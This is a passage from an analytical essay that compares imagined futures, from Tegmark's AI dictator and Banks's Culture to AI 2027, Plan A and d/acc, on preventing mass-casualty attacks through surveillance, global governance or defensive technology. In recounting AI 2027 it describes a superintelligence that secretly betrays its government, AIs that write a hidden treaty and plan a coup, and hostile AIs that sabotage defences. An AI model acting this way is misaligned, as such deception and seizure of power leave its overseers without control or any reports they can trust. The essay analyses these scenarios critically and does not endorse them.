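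It is unclear whether the bracelet could prevent a first offence. In Tegmark's example of an assault, the AI detects that two people are in the same place, that one is crying for help and that both bracelets are moving as they would in a fight. It disables the attacker with crippling pain and then unconsciousness. That would stop a beating partway through, but to stop a plague the AI would have to act while the attacker was still preparing it. A bracelet that tracks position, health and speech would reveal little about someone working silently and alone with a flask. Tegmark calls the dictator "essentially omniscient", so it presumably has other sources of information, but he doesn't say what they are.

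He makes life there pleasant in ways that have little to do with the policing. Nobody is poor or ill, and nobody has to work. The AI has divided the Earth into sectors for interests such as art, learning, wildlife, religion and parties, and people can usually move between them freely. Most people know they live under extreme surveillance and think this is good.

The AI also enforces the local morals of each sector. If two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison, they must choose between prison and leaving forever. These rules go well beyond what is needed to prevent mass destruction, so a writer could remove them without making the world less safe. Tegmark lists other drawbacks. Some inhabitants want more say over their society but keep quiet, because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Many find life pleasant but meaningless, since the AI has already made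 every discovery and will supply any improvement they ask for.

Another of the twelve, the "egalitarian utopia", comes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*. It has no superintelligence, and people share the products of robot labour. Neural implants connect them to a network called Vertebrane. Its computers monitor what people see and hear, and temporarily take away control of their muscles if they seem about to commit a crime. This policing is aimed at first offences and is at least as intrusive as the bracelet. Yet Tegmark gives it one sentence, after explaining how the implants make exercise painless, and his first objection to this society concerns its treatment of robots. The implant is also voluntary, so a determined attacker could decline it.

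### The Culture and its slap-drones

Iain M. Banks's novels describe the Culture, a civilisation of some thirty trillion people who live across the galaxy without money or scarcity, alongside immensely capable AIs called Minds. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks says it has no laws, only manners, which people enforce by not inviting offenders to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and assigned a slap-drone, a machine that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. People who are violent but haven't killed anyone get something milder.

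*why culture wins* (2018), an essay on the novels, presents the slap-drone as the kind of invention that removes the need for a criminal justice system. That is plausible for ordinary murder, but the drone arrives only after the first killing, which is too late if the first killer releases a plague. If the Culture is safe from its own citizens, something other than the slap-drone must protect it from attacks on that scale.

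One candidate is surveillance. According to *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* in The New Atlantis, the Minds monitor every inhabitant to make sure they are content, and every citizen has a "terminal" for asking questions, ordering goods and sending messages. In *The Player of Games*, the main character explains that it is hard to get away with anything when everybody has a terminal. But citizens can tell the Minds to stop listening to their conversations, and the Minds apparently do, at least for a time. A plotter could do the same, but might still have to order any equipment through a terminal.

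Another candidate is a lack of motive. Banks says that people who have everything they want have little reason to steal, and that most megalomaniacs are content to rule imaginary empires in elaborate games. But the Culture has 30 trillion people. If one in a million wanted to cause mass destruction, as Bostrom finds plausible for our own world, that would be 30 million people. Even if the share were a million times smaller, there would still be 30.

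The Culture's size may protect it better than its citizens' good nature. Most people live on Orbitals, artificial rings that each hold up to about 50 billion. Killing 15 per cent of the Culture would mean destroying 90 full Orbitals, so an attack that would destroy a single-planet civilisation would be only a local disaster for the Culture. Humanity would not have this protection in the first decades after AGI.

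Banks includes one clear case of prevention. Someone who wants to set up as a god on a backward planet may fly there in a private starship, but Contact, the branch of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, may follow. It can do whatever it thinks necessary to stop any harm, even if the person has committed no previous offence. Contact watches only the few people who have acquired a dangerous capability and set out to use it.

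The policing is easy to forget, because Banks shows people who live for centuries, do only the work they enjoy and vote on any issue they choose to raise. Norman's doctoral thesis, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, describes the series as Banks's "personal utopia". The New Atlantis is more critical and holds that all power remains with the Minds. On either reading, the people being watched depend on the goodwill of machines they could not resist, as they do under Tegmark's dictator, though the Minds treat them more politely.

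### A hundred innocent people for every plotter

Any system for finding plotters will also flag innocent people. Suppose that the world has 8 billion people, that one in a million, or 8,000, is plotting mass destruction, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000. It would catch 7,920 plotters and miss 80. It would also flag about 800,000 innocent people, roughly 100 for every plotter it catches. Most of the alarms would be false, even though the detector is very accurate, because innocent people vastly outnumber plotters.

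A flagged person therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter. Bostrom happens to use a similar figure when he imagines a frightened government locking up anyone who, on unreliable evidence, has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. In "easy nukes", he expects that after a few great cities had been ruined, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also mentions milder policies, such as keeping people under weak suspicion away from dangerous materials, or making only people on a long list wear the tag.

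The calculation assumes that the detector checks each person once, but a tag would check its wearer continually. If one innocent person in 10,000 set it off each day, there would be 800,000 daily false alarms, and the average person would cause one about every 27 years. Officers who spent ten minutes on each would need around 17,000 eight-hour shifts a day, which is a small force for a whole planet. Most people could put up with a false alarm if it only meant a voice asking what is in the flask, but if every alarm led to an arrest, the police would make 292 million wrongful arrests a year.

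Human review can therefore greatly reduce false alarms, but it increases the number of missed plotters. Suppose an officer reviews the people flagged by a single round of screening, clearing 99 of every 100 who are innocent and mistakenly releasing one of every 100 plotters. The table compares this with the detector alone and with a detector whose false-alarm and miss rates are both 100 times lower.

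| System | Plotters it catches | Plotters it misses | Innocent people it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 7,920 | 80 | 800,000 |
| Detector followed by an officer | 7,841 | 159 | 8,000 |
| Detector with 100 times fewer errors | 7,999 | 0.8 on average | 8,000 |

The 80 missed plotters are the more serious problem. If all of them succeeded, they would have to kill an average of 15 million people each to kill 15 per cent of humanity. Civilisation might therefore survive with this detector if city-destroying bombs were easy to make, though with terrible losses. Against a pathogen that can kill billions from one release, missing 80 plotters is hardly better than missing all 8,000. Even the detector with 100 times fewer errors would have about a 55 per cent chance of missing at least one. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require a detector that misses only about one plotter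 in 800,000.

### Would a superintelligence make fewer mistakes?

A superintelligence would probably cause far fewer false alarms. It could examine every alert as an expert biologist would, check what the person had ordered and read, and ask sensible questions before involving anybody else. With Tegmark's bracelet it could sedate someone within moments, so it wouldn't have to decide weeks ahead who was a plotter. It could wait until the act was unmistakable, provided there was still time to stop it. There would be time if the person had to assemble a bomb, but there might not be if they only had to open a vial.

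Reducing the misses is harder. A researcher making a vaccine and a terrorist making a weapon may do exactly the same things until the last day, and even the most intelligent system can't tell them apart if the recordings show no difference. More sensors would help, and so would reading people's intentions from their brains, but both would further reduce privacy.

Repeated observation helps only with mistakes that vary from day to day. If a detector had an independent 99 per cent chance of noticing a plotter each day, only one plotter in 10,000 would go unnoticed for two days, and a plot lasting months would almost certainly be detected. But a plotter who has found a blind spot in the detector will be missed every day for the same reason.

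Plotters may also have AI advice on how to look innocent. Tegmark's dictator AI forbids rivals, so plotters under it would have no superintelligence of their own. A future that gives everybody a superintelligent assistant lacks this protection unless the assistants report their owners or refuse to help them, which would make the assistants part of the police. The error rates depend on this contest between detection and concealment, so a writer can't assume that better technology brings them close to zero. Even the Minds make mistakes. In *Look to Windward* they secretly meddle in the politics of another species, the Chelgrians, and fail to foresee a civil war that kills billions.

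### Building it early and leaving it off

A reliable monitoring system takes years to build, and there may be only days of warning. Bostrom adds that people might deny the danger or be unable to discuss it openly without spreading the dangerous idea. He expects the destruction of a few cities to create overwhelming support for a High-tech Panopticon, but without such a demonstration, people might never be willing to act. A pathogen that killed billions on its first release would give no demonstration before the catastrophe.

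A system built in advance and kept on standby would need only enough warning for someone to switch it on. Most of the time nobody would be watching, but people would have the tags or cameras in their homes and the stations would have trained staff.

Keeping such a system ready would be more intrusive than it sounds, because its false-alarm rate would be unknown until the software had run on ordinary people's lives. If the rate turned out on the first day to be one in 100 instead of one in 10,000, the officers would face 80 million false alarms while the one real attacker proceeded. The authorities would therefore have to test the system beforehand on a great many people, so it could never be entirely off.

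Bostrom quotes the privacy writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that officials switch on only with a warrant and use scrupulously for years. Sanchez warns that the cameras would be hard to dismantle and "too potent a tool of control" if they fell into the wrong hands. Bostrom suggests reducing this risk through structured transparency, which would show officials only the facts they were entitled to see. He adds that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for the protection the surveillance would provide.

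He also argues that building early might make totalitarianism less likely, because a careful project begun in calm times could forestall a reckless one begun in a panic. This is persuasive if a frightened government would build a surveillance system anyway. He thinks societies may also drift close to total surveillance without any crisis, through convenient apps, targeted advertising and efforts to stop crimes such as child abuse. In that case, he argues, a system designed deliberately with safeguards would be better than an accidental one without them. But a frightened government could remove the safeguards from a system that was already installed, and could then use it without waiting years for one to be built.

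## Futures that rely on strong global governance

Even a perfect surveillance system stops attackers only in the countries that install it. In the earlier illustration, a world without police would suffer ten disasters a year. If every country but one stopped all its attackers, and the last country had 1 per cent of the world's people capable of causing a disaster, attackers there would still cause one every ten years on average. Disasters would probably be more frequent than that, because plotters would move there.

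Persuasion alone is unlikely to get every country to police its citizens closely. The United Nations has 193 member states, and if each had an independent 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be only about 14 per cent. Bostrom compares a state that refuses, perhaps because its constitution guarantees privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if the refusing state is otherwise well run. He thinks other states would have grounds for complaint, but they would need some way to make it comply.

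A government can also be the attacker, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario. For this case, Bostrom proposes an authority that orders every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspects as intrusively as necessary, or one that keeps its own arsenal in case somebody rebuilds theirs. Giving states more control over their own citizens would not replace such an authority, and he notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

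States might agree to such an authority, or a dominant power might impose it, which Bostrom grants would be enough in theory. Both routes appear in depictions of the future, sometimes in combination.

### The world government in *AI 2027*

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario, in 2025. It has two endings, and the more hopeful one, "slowdown", concludes with a world government.

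In the story, China wants both sides to slow down in late 2027, and diplomats discuss an international inspection agency for AI. Neither government trusts the other enough, so nothing happens, and the American president decides to win the race outright. The two countries reach a deal in July 2028, negotiated by their superintelligent AIs. The Chinese AI secretly cares nothing for China and offers to betray it in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs write a public treaty and a hidden one between themselves, both enforced by the same mechanism. The American AI reports the whole arrangement to the White House, while the Chinese government hears only about the public treaty.

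Under the treaty, both countries replace their AI chips with chips that can run only treaty-abiding AI. They don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of the chips on both sides run treaty-abiding AI, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to fight and defeat the AI in its own.

Around 2030, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years, and elections follow. Similar events happen elsewhere. Countries then join a strongly federal world government under the United Nations' name, though the United States plainly controls it.

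It covers individuals as well as states, which matters because AI could help an individual cause a catastrophe. When researchers ask an earlier AI for the most dangerous thing it could do, it produces plans for mirror life, an organism built from mirror-image molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. Later, people carry a superintelligent adviser on their phones that tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics", presumably including mirror life. The government also runs a superintelligent surveillance system. The scenario describes it in two sentences, as a system that some people would call dystopian but that mostly limits itself to real crime.

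This ending passes the test, with one gap. The public gets a superhuman AI in May 2028, about two years before the world government appears. Until then, countries without such surveillance would depend heavily on the AI to refuse dangerous requests.

In the scenario, a committee of ten to twenty technology executives and officials, including the president, controls the American AIs. The scenario leaves open whether the committee hands this power to Congress and eventually to the public, or keeps it indefinitely. Rodriguez and Cox, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, count the outcome as an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo's team presents the ending as a forecast and says it does not endorse many of the actions in it.

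### A deal between two powers

The same team, the AI Futures Project, has since described what it would recommend. In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains how this would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres, which each side's auditors can inspect. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If one side hid the other 1.5 per cent and used them to train a military AI, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both governments raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, and in the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most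 brilliant humans. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but have no real vote.

The governments control individuals through the machines they use, so nobody has to wear a freedom tag. Everyone in the world can use the AIs, but the AIs run only in monitored data centres. The governments also confine AI-assisted industry to special economic zones that all of them watch, because otherwise somebody could use the technology that cures cancer to make a bioweapon. This is an attractive way to combine wide access with safety, and it works as long as mass destruction requires a large data centre or an advanced factory. It would not stop "easy nukes", which need only glass, metal and a battery.

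The arrangement also weakens with time. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous AI that once needed a data centre the size of a city may need only a university department's computers. Neither government could then be sure that the other wasn't hiding a few such machines. The post acknowledges that preventing this entirely could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions", or a general slowdown of economic progress.

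The plan therefore relies on researchers using the genius-level AIs to work out how to make AI reliably trustworthy before the deal breaks down. Around 2040, governments give trustworthy AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people still decide ordinary policy. If a president ordered a nuclear launch for no good reason, the AI would refuse. That would meet Bostrom's requirement for Type-2a dangers if the AIs are as trustworthy as everyone believes.

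Until then, it is unclear how the two powers would settle a dispute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, objects that each side's main sanction is to destroy the other's most valuable AI investments, and that the other would then retaliate. It asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". This gap is serious because such a drastic threat isn't believable against small violations, and a series of small violations could ruin the agreement. A court or an agreed scale of penalties might fill the gap, but each side would have to accept decisions that went against it.

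The record of arms control is not encouraging either. *Introducing Plan A* itself cites two examples. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a stricter treaty, again led by the United States and China, that would stop the advance instead of pacing it. The treaty would limit the computation used in training and ban research that advances towards superintelligence. The research ban would require more policing than a limit on chips because it would apply to individual scientists, who may not need a data centre to come up with dangerous ideas.

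### An entente of democracies

A state or coalition can gain dominance without its rivals' agreement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a version of this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies, which he calls an "entente", would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep the best equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its strategy. More and more countries would accept this offer, until the remaining opponents preferred giving up the competition to facing a much stronger enemy.

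Such a coalition could compel governments to do almost anything, by force or by withholding medicines and technology. But the proposal deals with rivalry between states and barely covers private attackers. The coalition could insist that every country monitor its biology laboratories, but it might not, and its own members might be the most reluctant to monitor their citizens. Whether the entente would protect people from a printed pathogen therefore depends on what it does after it wins its rivalry with China.

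The most dangerous time might come just before then. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that if the United States began to pull clearly ahead, China might have a reason to stop it by force while that was still possible. The strategy could therefore create a Type-2a danger before it removed one.

Max Tegmark objects that the strategy fails even for someone who cares only about American national security. In his view, developers are much closer to building superintelligence than to knowing how to control it, so the winner of the race would lose control to its own machine. He wants each government to impose binding safety standards on its own companies, which he thinks would be in its interest whatever the other did, and to develop AI that remains a controllable tool.

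This objection is strong if the race leaves no time to solve the control problem, but much weaker if someone solves it first. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is close to an entente with one member, and it turns out well because the leading American company gives up most of its lead to replace an AI it can't trust. Kokotajlo's team calls the ending's technical assumptions optimistic. Even if they proved correct, the losing side could still start a war.

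### Outgrowing everyone else

One country could also come to dominate without conquering or even threatening anybody. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make economic growth much faster, and perhaps to make it keep accelerating, in which case a small head start can become enormous. They illustrate this with two economies that follow the same path, one of them a step ahead. If the size of the follower at time t is e raised to the power t², the leader's is e raised to the power (t + 1)², and the ratio between them is

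e^((t + 1)² − t²) = e^(2t + 1).

The leader begins about 2.7 times as large as the follower. It is 20 times as large at t = 1 and nearly 150 times as large at t = 2. If both economies grew at the same constant rate, the ratio would never change.

Countries can also diverge quickly if they grow at different constant rates. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. From an equal start, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. Both calculations assume that the slower country can't copy the leader's methods. That assumption may be wrong, since countries have often caught up by copying.

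If one country or coalition became much more powerful than all the others together, it would in effect be the world government. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a second route, in which the major powers agree to stronger global governance because they can't manage rapid change separately or want to avoid racing one another. They don't recommend either route. They list global government among the developments that could fix a set of values in place, and they consider the design of its institutions, possibly including a written constitution, enormously important.

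Governance by dominance could compel whatever the dominant power chose, while governance by agreement could compel only what its members had agreed to. But AI might make those agreements far more dependable. The paper suggests that two countries could verifiably restrict their automated armies to obey a treaty, or build "treaty bots", independent AIs that enforce an agreement between them. Historically, a government that broke a treaty could still count on its own soldiers, but it couldn't count on an army restricted in this way.

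None of this stops a private attacker. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that better surveillance could help catch bioterrorists, but they treat it as a separate development that might arrive with or without a global government. A writer who borrows their account of how the world unites must still decide what that world does about the medicine printers.

### Security first, decisions later

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first reach "existential security", a condition in which the risk of permanent ruin is low and stays low. People could then take as long as they needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best before committing to anything irreversible. This period is known as the long reflection, and MacAskill has supported a similar idea.

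Achieving security before settling other large questions is appealing because people who disagree about almost everything else can agree that they don't want to die in a plague. The objection is that becoming secure itself requires large decisions, some of them irreversible. Somebody has to decide who commands the force that stops attacks, what counts as an attack, how closely to watch people, and whether a country may leave.

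These decisions could extend to space. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that less than a minute of the Sun's output would supply enough energy to send ten billion one-kilogram probes into space at 99 per cent of the speed of light, and nobody could catch up with them afterwards. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, as the two think likely, whoever settles them first might own them forever. To keep the question open for the long reflection, an authority would have to stop every premature launch. It would therefore need the power to forbid acts that harm nobody on Earth, which goes beyond the power to prevent mass destruction that Bostrom's argument supports.

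One reply is that the early decisions could be provisional. For example, a treaty could allow amendments and expire after twenty years unless its members renewed it. But if large countries can leave, everyone's security lasts only until one does, and forbidding them to leave would be an irreversible decision about government, made before the reflection begins. The best compromise may be to make a few rules very hard to repeal, such as the ban on weapons of mass destruction, and everything else easy to change. MacAskill accepts something like this in *What We Owe the Future*, granting that preventing a wider lock-in of values may require locking in some institutions.

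The timing makes the problem worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power may be possible only before an intelligence explosion, a very rapid increase in AI capabilities, while nobody yet knows who will end up with the most power. People would then have to make some of the most important constitutional choices at the start, when they have reflected the least.

The objection refutes the claim that humanity could postpone all its big decisions until it is safe, but it doesn't show that people should give up on postponing the others. A future without a global authority would also settle things permanently, since the first country to launch its probes would have chosen for everyone. But a hopeful story that begins with humanity already secure and deliberating leaves out the most contentious part, and its writer should explain who established that security and on what terms.

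### The distance from here in late 2026

International discussion of AI has broadened considerably. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, brought all 193 member states together with companies and researchers, and that a second is due in New York in May 2027. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight.

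The next day he told the Security Council what this would involve. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) lists common baselines for the most advanced systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also warned that AI's military capabilities were within reach of armed groups as well as states. Shared verification methods would be valuable because every treaty described above depends on them. But even if the effort succeeded completely by November 2027, it would not necessarily give anyone the power to stop a government that ignored the framework.

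The UN Security Council can in principle bind every state. In 2004, it passed Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have and enforce laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This is a modest example of global governance requiring domestic policing. But the resolution created no inspectors, and each of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto any measure against itself.

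Smaller groups have moved faster, but their commitments are only weakly binding. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The signatories promise shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as too weak. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

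The United States and China, whose cooperation Plan A depends on, are building separate arrangements. China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026, while the United States relies on executive action and companies' own plans rather than a treaty, according to Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that President Trump and technology executives reached an agreement in September based mainly on self-regulation.

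The proposal closest to Plan A's rising ceiling came from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. On 30 November, they suggested that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, The Next Web reported. Such an agreement could slow a race between the companies that joined it, but it would not bind a laboratory that stayed out or cover a dangerous invention that needed no advanced AI.

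## Futures that reject surveillance and world government

Some optimistic writers would reject a world government even if every country were willing to join it. They think free societies usually deal with a dangerous invention by inventing a defence, such as a vaccine or a better lock. They also think a central authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would itself be one of the most likely causes of one. Some doubt that the world is becoming vulnerable, while others accept the danger but think defence can contain it.

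### Hanson's missing trend

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in November 2018 on his own blog, Overcoming Bias. He wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, though people in the technology industry often warn of this.

He later added a remark by the writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also added one by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do.

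This fairly corrects the view that the danger has been growing steadily, but it is weaker evidence about the future. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from a chart of explosives drawn in 1932. Money and skilled helpers would also be plentiful in many hopeful futures. If lethality per dollar stayed the same while everyone became a hundred times richer, each small group could afford weapons a hundred times as lethal, and AI workers might replace the support team.

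Hanson also objects to reasoning from extreme cases. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more governance against unlikely disasters that call for less. He would rather improve governance, so that societies get more of its benefits and fewer of its drawbacks. This is sensible advice that Bostrom could accept, but anyone who depicts a future based on Hanson's doubts about the trend has to assume that technology never puts mass destruction within reach of a great many people.

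### Tabarrok's antidotes

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, by Maxwell Tabarrok, defends political liberty and rapid technological progress even if the urn contains black balls, technologies that would by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. Tabarrok points out that one invention can change how dangerous another is. For example, an engineered virus is less dangerous if a vaccine against it already exists. He assumes that a civilisation with every possible technology would be safe, so the danger comes only from the order in which technologies are discovered.

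In Tabarrok's example, an urn holds two balls, one black and the other its antidote. People who draw one at a time get the black ball before its antidote half the time, which never happens if they draw both together. Tabarrok concludes that more people working on more inventions at once makes the world safer.

The reasoning is valid, but the benefit is small unless people draw a large share of all inventions at once. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote. The chance of drawing the black ball before the antidote is 50 per cent if people draw one ball at a time, about 45 per cent if they draw ten at a time, and still 25 per cent if they draw fifty at a time. With ten black balls, each with its own antidote, the chance that every antidote arrives in time is about 1 in 1,000 for single draws and 1 in 400 for draws of ten.

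His argument for speed is stronger. When the weapon comes first, faster research shortens the wait for the antidote. If attackers would cause one disaster every ten years on average, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent during a ten-year wait and 39 per cent during a five-year wait. But manufacturing and distribution have to speed up too.

Tabarrok thinks it almost certain that every black ball has an antidote, because he estimates that at most about one ball in 500 million is black. But a vast number of harmless inventions does not guarantee that any of them counters a particular weapon. For "easy nukes" he suggests explosion-resistant buildings, or vehicles that would let people live very far apart. Living far apart is close to how the survivors end up in Bostrom's story, although Tabarrok's version includes better transport.

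Tabarrok also objects to the proposed remedy, a world state charged with preventing every catastrophe. He argues that such a state would first have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, find scapegoats and suppress any invention that might enrich its rivals. He compares this to the problem of controlling a powerful AI, because Bostrom describes no mechanism that would keep the state to its purpose if a religious, racial or oligarchic faction captured it. The state might also keep nuclear weapons and run an AI that watches everybody, the two technologies he considers the most dangerous of our time. A government that can solve a problem also won't necessarily do so. Most states could tax carbon emissions, but spend billions subsidising fossil fuels.

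A world state would have no foreign rivals to use new weapons against, so Tabarrok may be too confident that it would seek them. Even if he is right about the remedy, a writer who rejects it still has to explain why nobody releases the pathogen. Tabarrok sees some merit in modestly stronger policing of particular technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but warns that bans may not work as intended. If governments banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies such as GE and Hitachi would obey, but North Korea might not.

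### Making the world more mountainous

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has the most developed plan for doing without a central protector. He calls it d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, and introduced it in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. The plan is to develop technologies that protect people and spread power faster than those that do harm or concentrate it. It covers defences against physical attack, disease, hacking and manipulation.

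Buterin often explains the politics with geography. People on the Mongolian steppes had to conquer or be conquered, whereas mountains and rivers protect people who want to be left alone. His models are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where many people long lived outside the control of states. He hopes technology can give everyone similar protection. Where defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by the rule of the strongest.

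Buterin agrees with Bostrom that a world in which attack is easy faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking permanent control as its protector. But unlike Bostrom, he thinks people can make attack hard.

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin discusses Bostrom's "freedom tag", a wearable surveillance device, and objects that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He cites Covid, when several governments had funded research that may have started the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) addresses the vulnerable world hypothesis and recommends defences that "armor the sheep" over those that "hunt down all the wolves". He argues that universal surveillance needs a dominant power, so it is unworkable in a world without one, and that a hostile AI could take over a centralised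 defence and use it to attack.

### An outbreak in 2042

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes hopeful uses of technology, has published a d/acc scenario that runs to 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing Buterin and others, to make an often abstract idea concrete. In the scenario, decentralised projects and new ways of coordinating people drive progress in science, government and infrastructure.

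Buterin has also written a short vignette about an epidemic in 2042. Monitoring of wastewater and social media has already caught two potential pandemics early. This time, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, give a 60 per cent chance of at least 10,000 cases. Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence, and by the next day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it from a single breath or from 15 minutes in a room. Any modern medical facility in the world will be able to make a vaccine within weeks from open instructions. Most people do nothing and rely on their buildings' filters and ventilation. Someone with a weak immune system asks a personal AI to recommend restaurants with clean air.

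If a tester beeps, people are supposed to put on a mask, and those who test positive are supposed to stay at home. Only 60 per cent comply, but because the air is already so clean, that is enough for each patient to infect fewer than one other person on average, and the disease disappears in two months. In simulations, the same virus would have been perhaps five times worse than Covid if it had appeared twenty years earlier.

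Nobody in the story has to find out whether someone released the virus on purpose. This answers the problem of the apocalyptic residual, because an air filter works just as well against an attacker who is willing to die. The world of 2042 has a lot of monitoring, but the testers check for viruses rather than plotters, and cryptography hides whose data is whose.

Buterin gives rough numbers for such defences in his response to *AI 2027*. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt warnings to infected people by 3, and a stronger immune response in the airways by 1.5. The product of these factors is 18. Buterin puts the combined reduction at perhaps 10 to 20 times and thinks it would stop even measles from spreading. Each measles patient is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to one or fewer, but a tenfold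 reduction would not.

Coverage matters just as much. Suppose each patient with a new pathogen would otherwise infect 15 others. With the full 18-fold reduction, each would infect only 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak would die out. If clean air reached only the places where 80 per cent of transmission happens, it would cut transmission 2.5-fold instead of 4-fold, and the combined reduction would fall from 18-fold to about 11-fold. Each patient would then infect 1.3 others, and the outbreak would grow. D/acc therefore doesn't need guards, but it does need equipment in nearly everyone's buildings, including those in poor countries.

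Much of this equipment has so far only been proposed. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense was still urging the United States to invest in AI-enabled disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures (*An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense*). The vignette also covers only disease. Buterin grants that his biological defences would not stop mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thinks it fairly clear how people could defend against both.

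### Body armour and murderers

Kokotajlo, whose scenario Buterin was criticising, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He would also prefer to protect potential victims rather than hunt attackers, but thinks that this often isn't feasible. For example, societies deal with murder by hunting murderers because they can't feasibly give everybody body armour. He believes that attack generally beats defence with AI. He challenged Buterin to write a d/acc scenario running to about 2035, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who would build each defence in time.

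Buterin and Kokotajlo are partly arguing about hostile AIs rather than human terrorists. Buterin was responding to the ending of *AI 2027* in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone. Kokotajlo answers that if the most capable AIs are all hostile, they will quietly fail to build whichever defences matter. His objection is much weaker if the attackers are human terrorists and the best AIs work for the defenders.

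Buterin's argument that defences against a hostile AI need not be perfect also does not apply to a cult that wants to end the world. He says that a good chance of failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose. The cult may be willing to take the same odds, and to try again if it fails.

In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligence, doubted that defences would arrive first. He asked why, if defensive AI always stays ahead, nobody had built in advance an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. He noted that even Covid had not led to massive investment in defences against the next disaster. The researcher Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He thought defenders whose AI was six months behind might still cope, because attackers and defenders both need years to build things in the physical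 world.

All these worlds need defence to beat attack for every serious threat. If there were ten threats and defence had an independent 90 per cent chance of beating each, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of beating all ten. The true chance may be higher because successes could be correlated. For example, an AI that is good at designing vaccines may also be good at finding software flaws. But perfectly clean air would not protect a city from a cheap nuclear bomb. Preventive policing depends less on the kind of weapon, because it looks for the people making it.

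### A stop switch for AI chips

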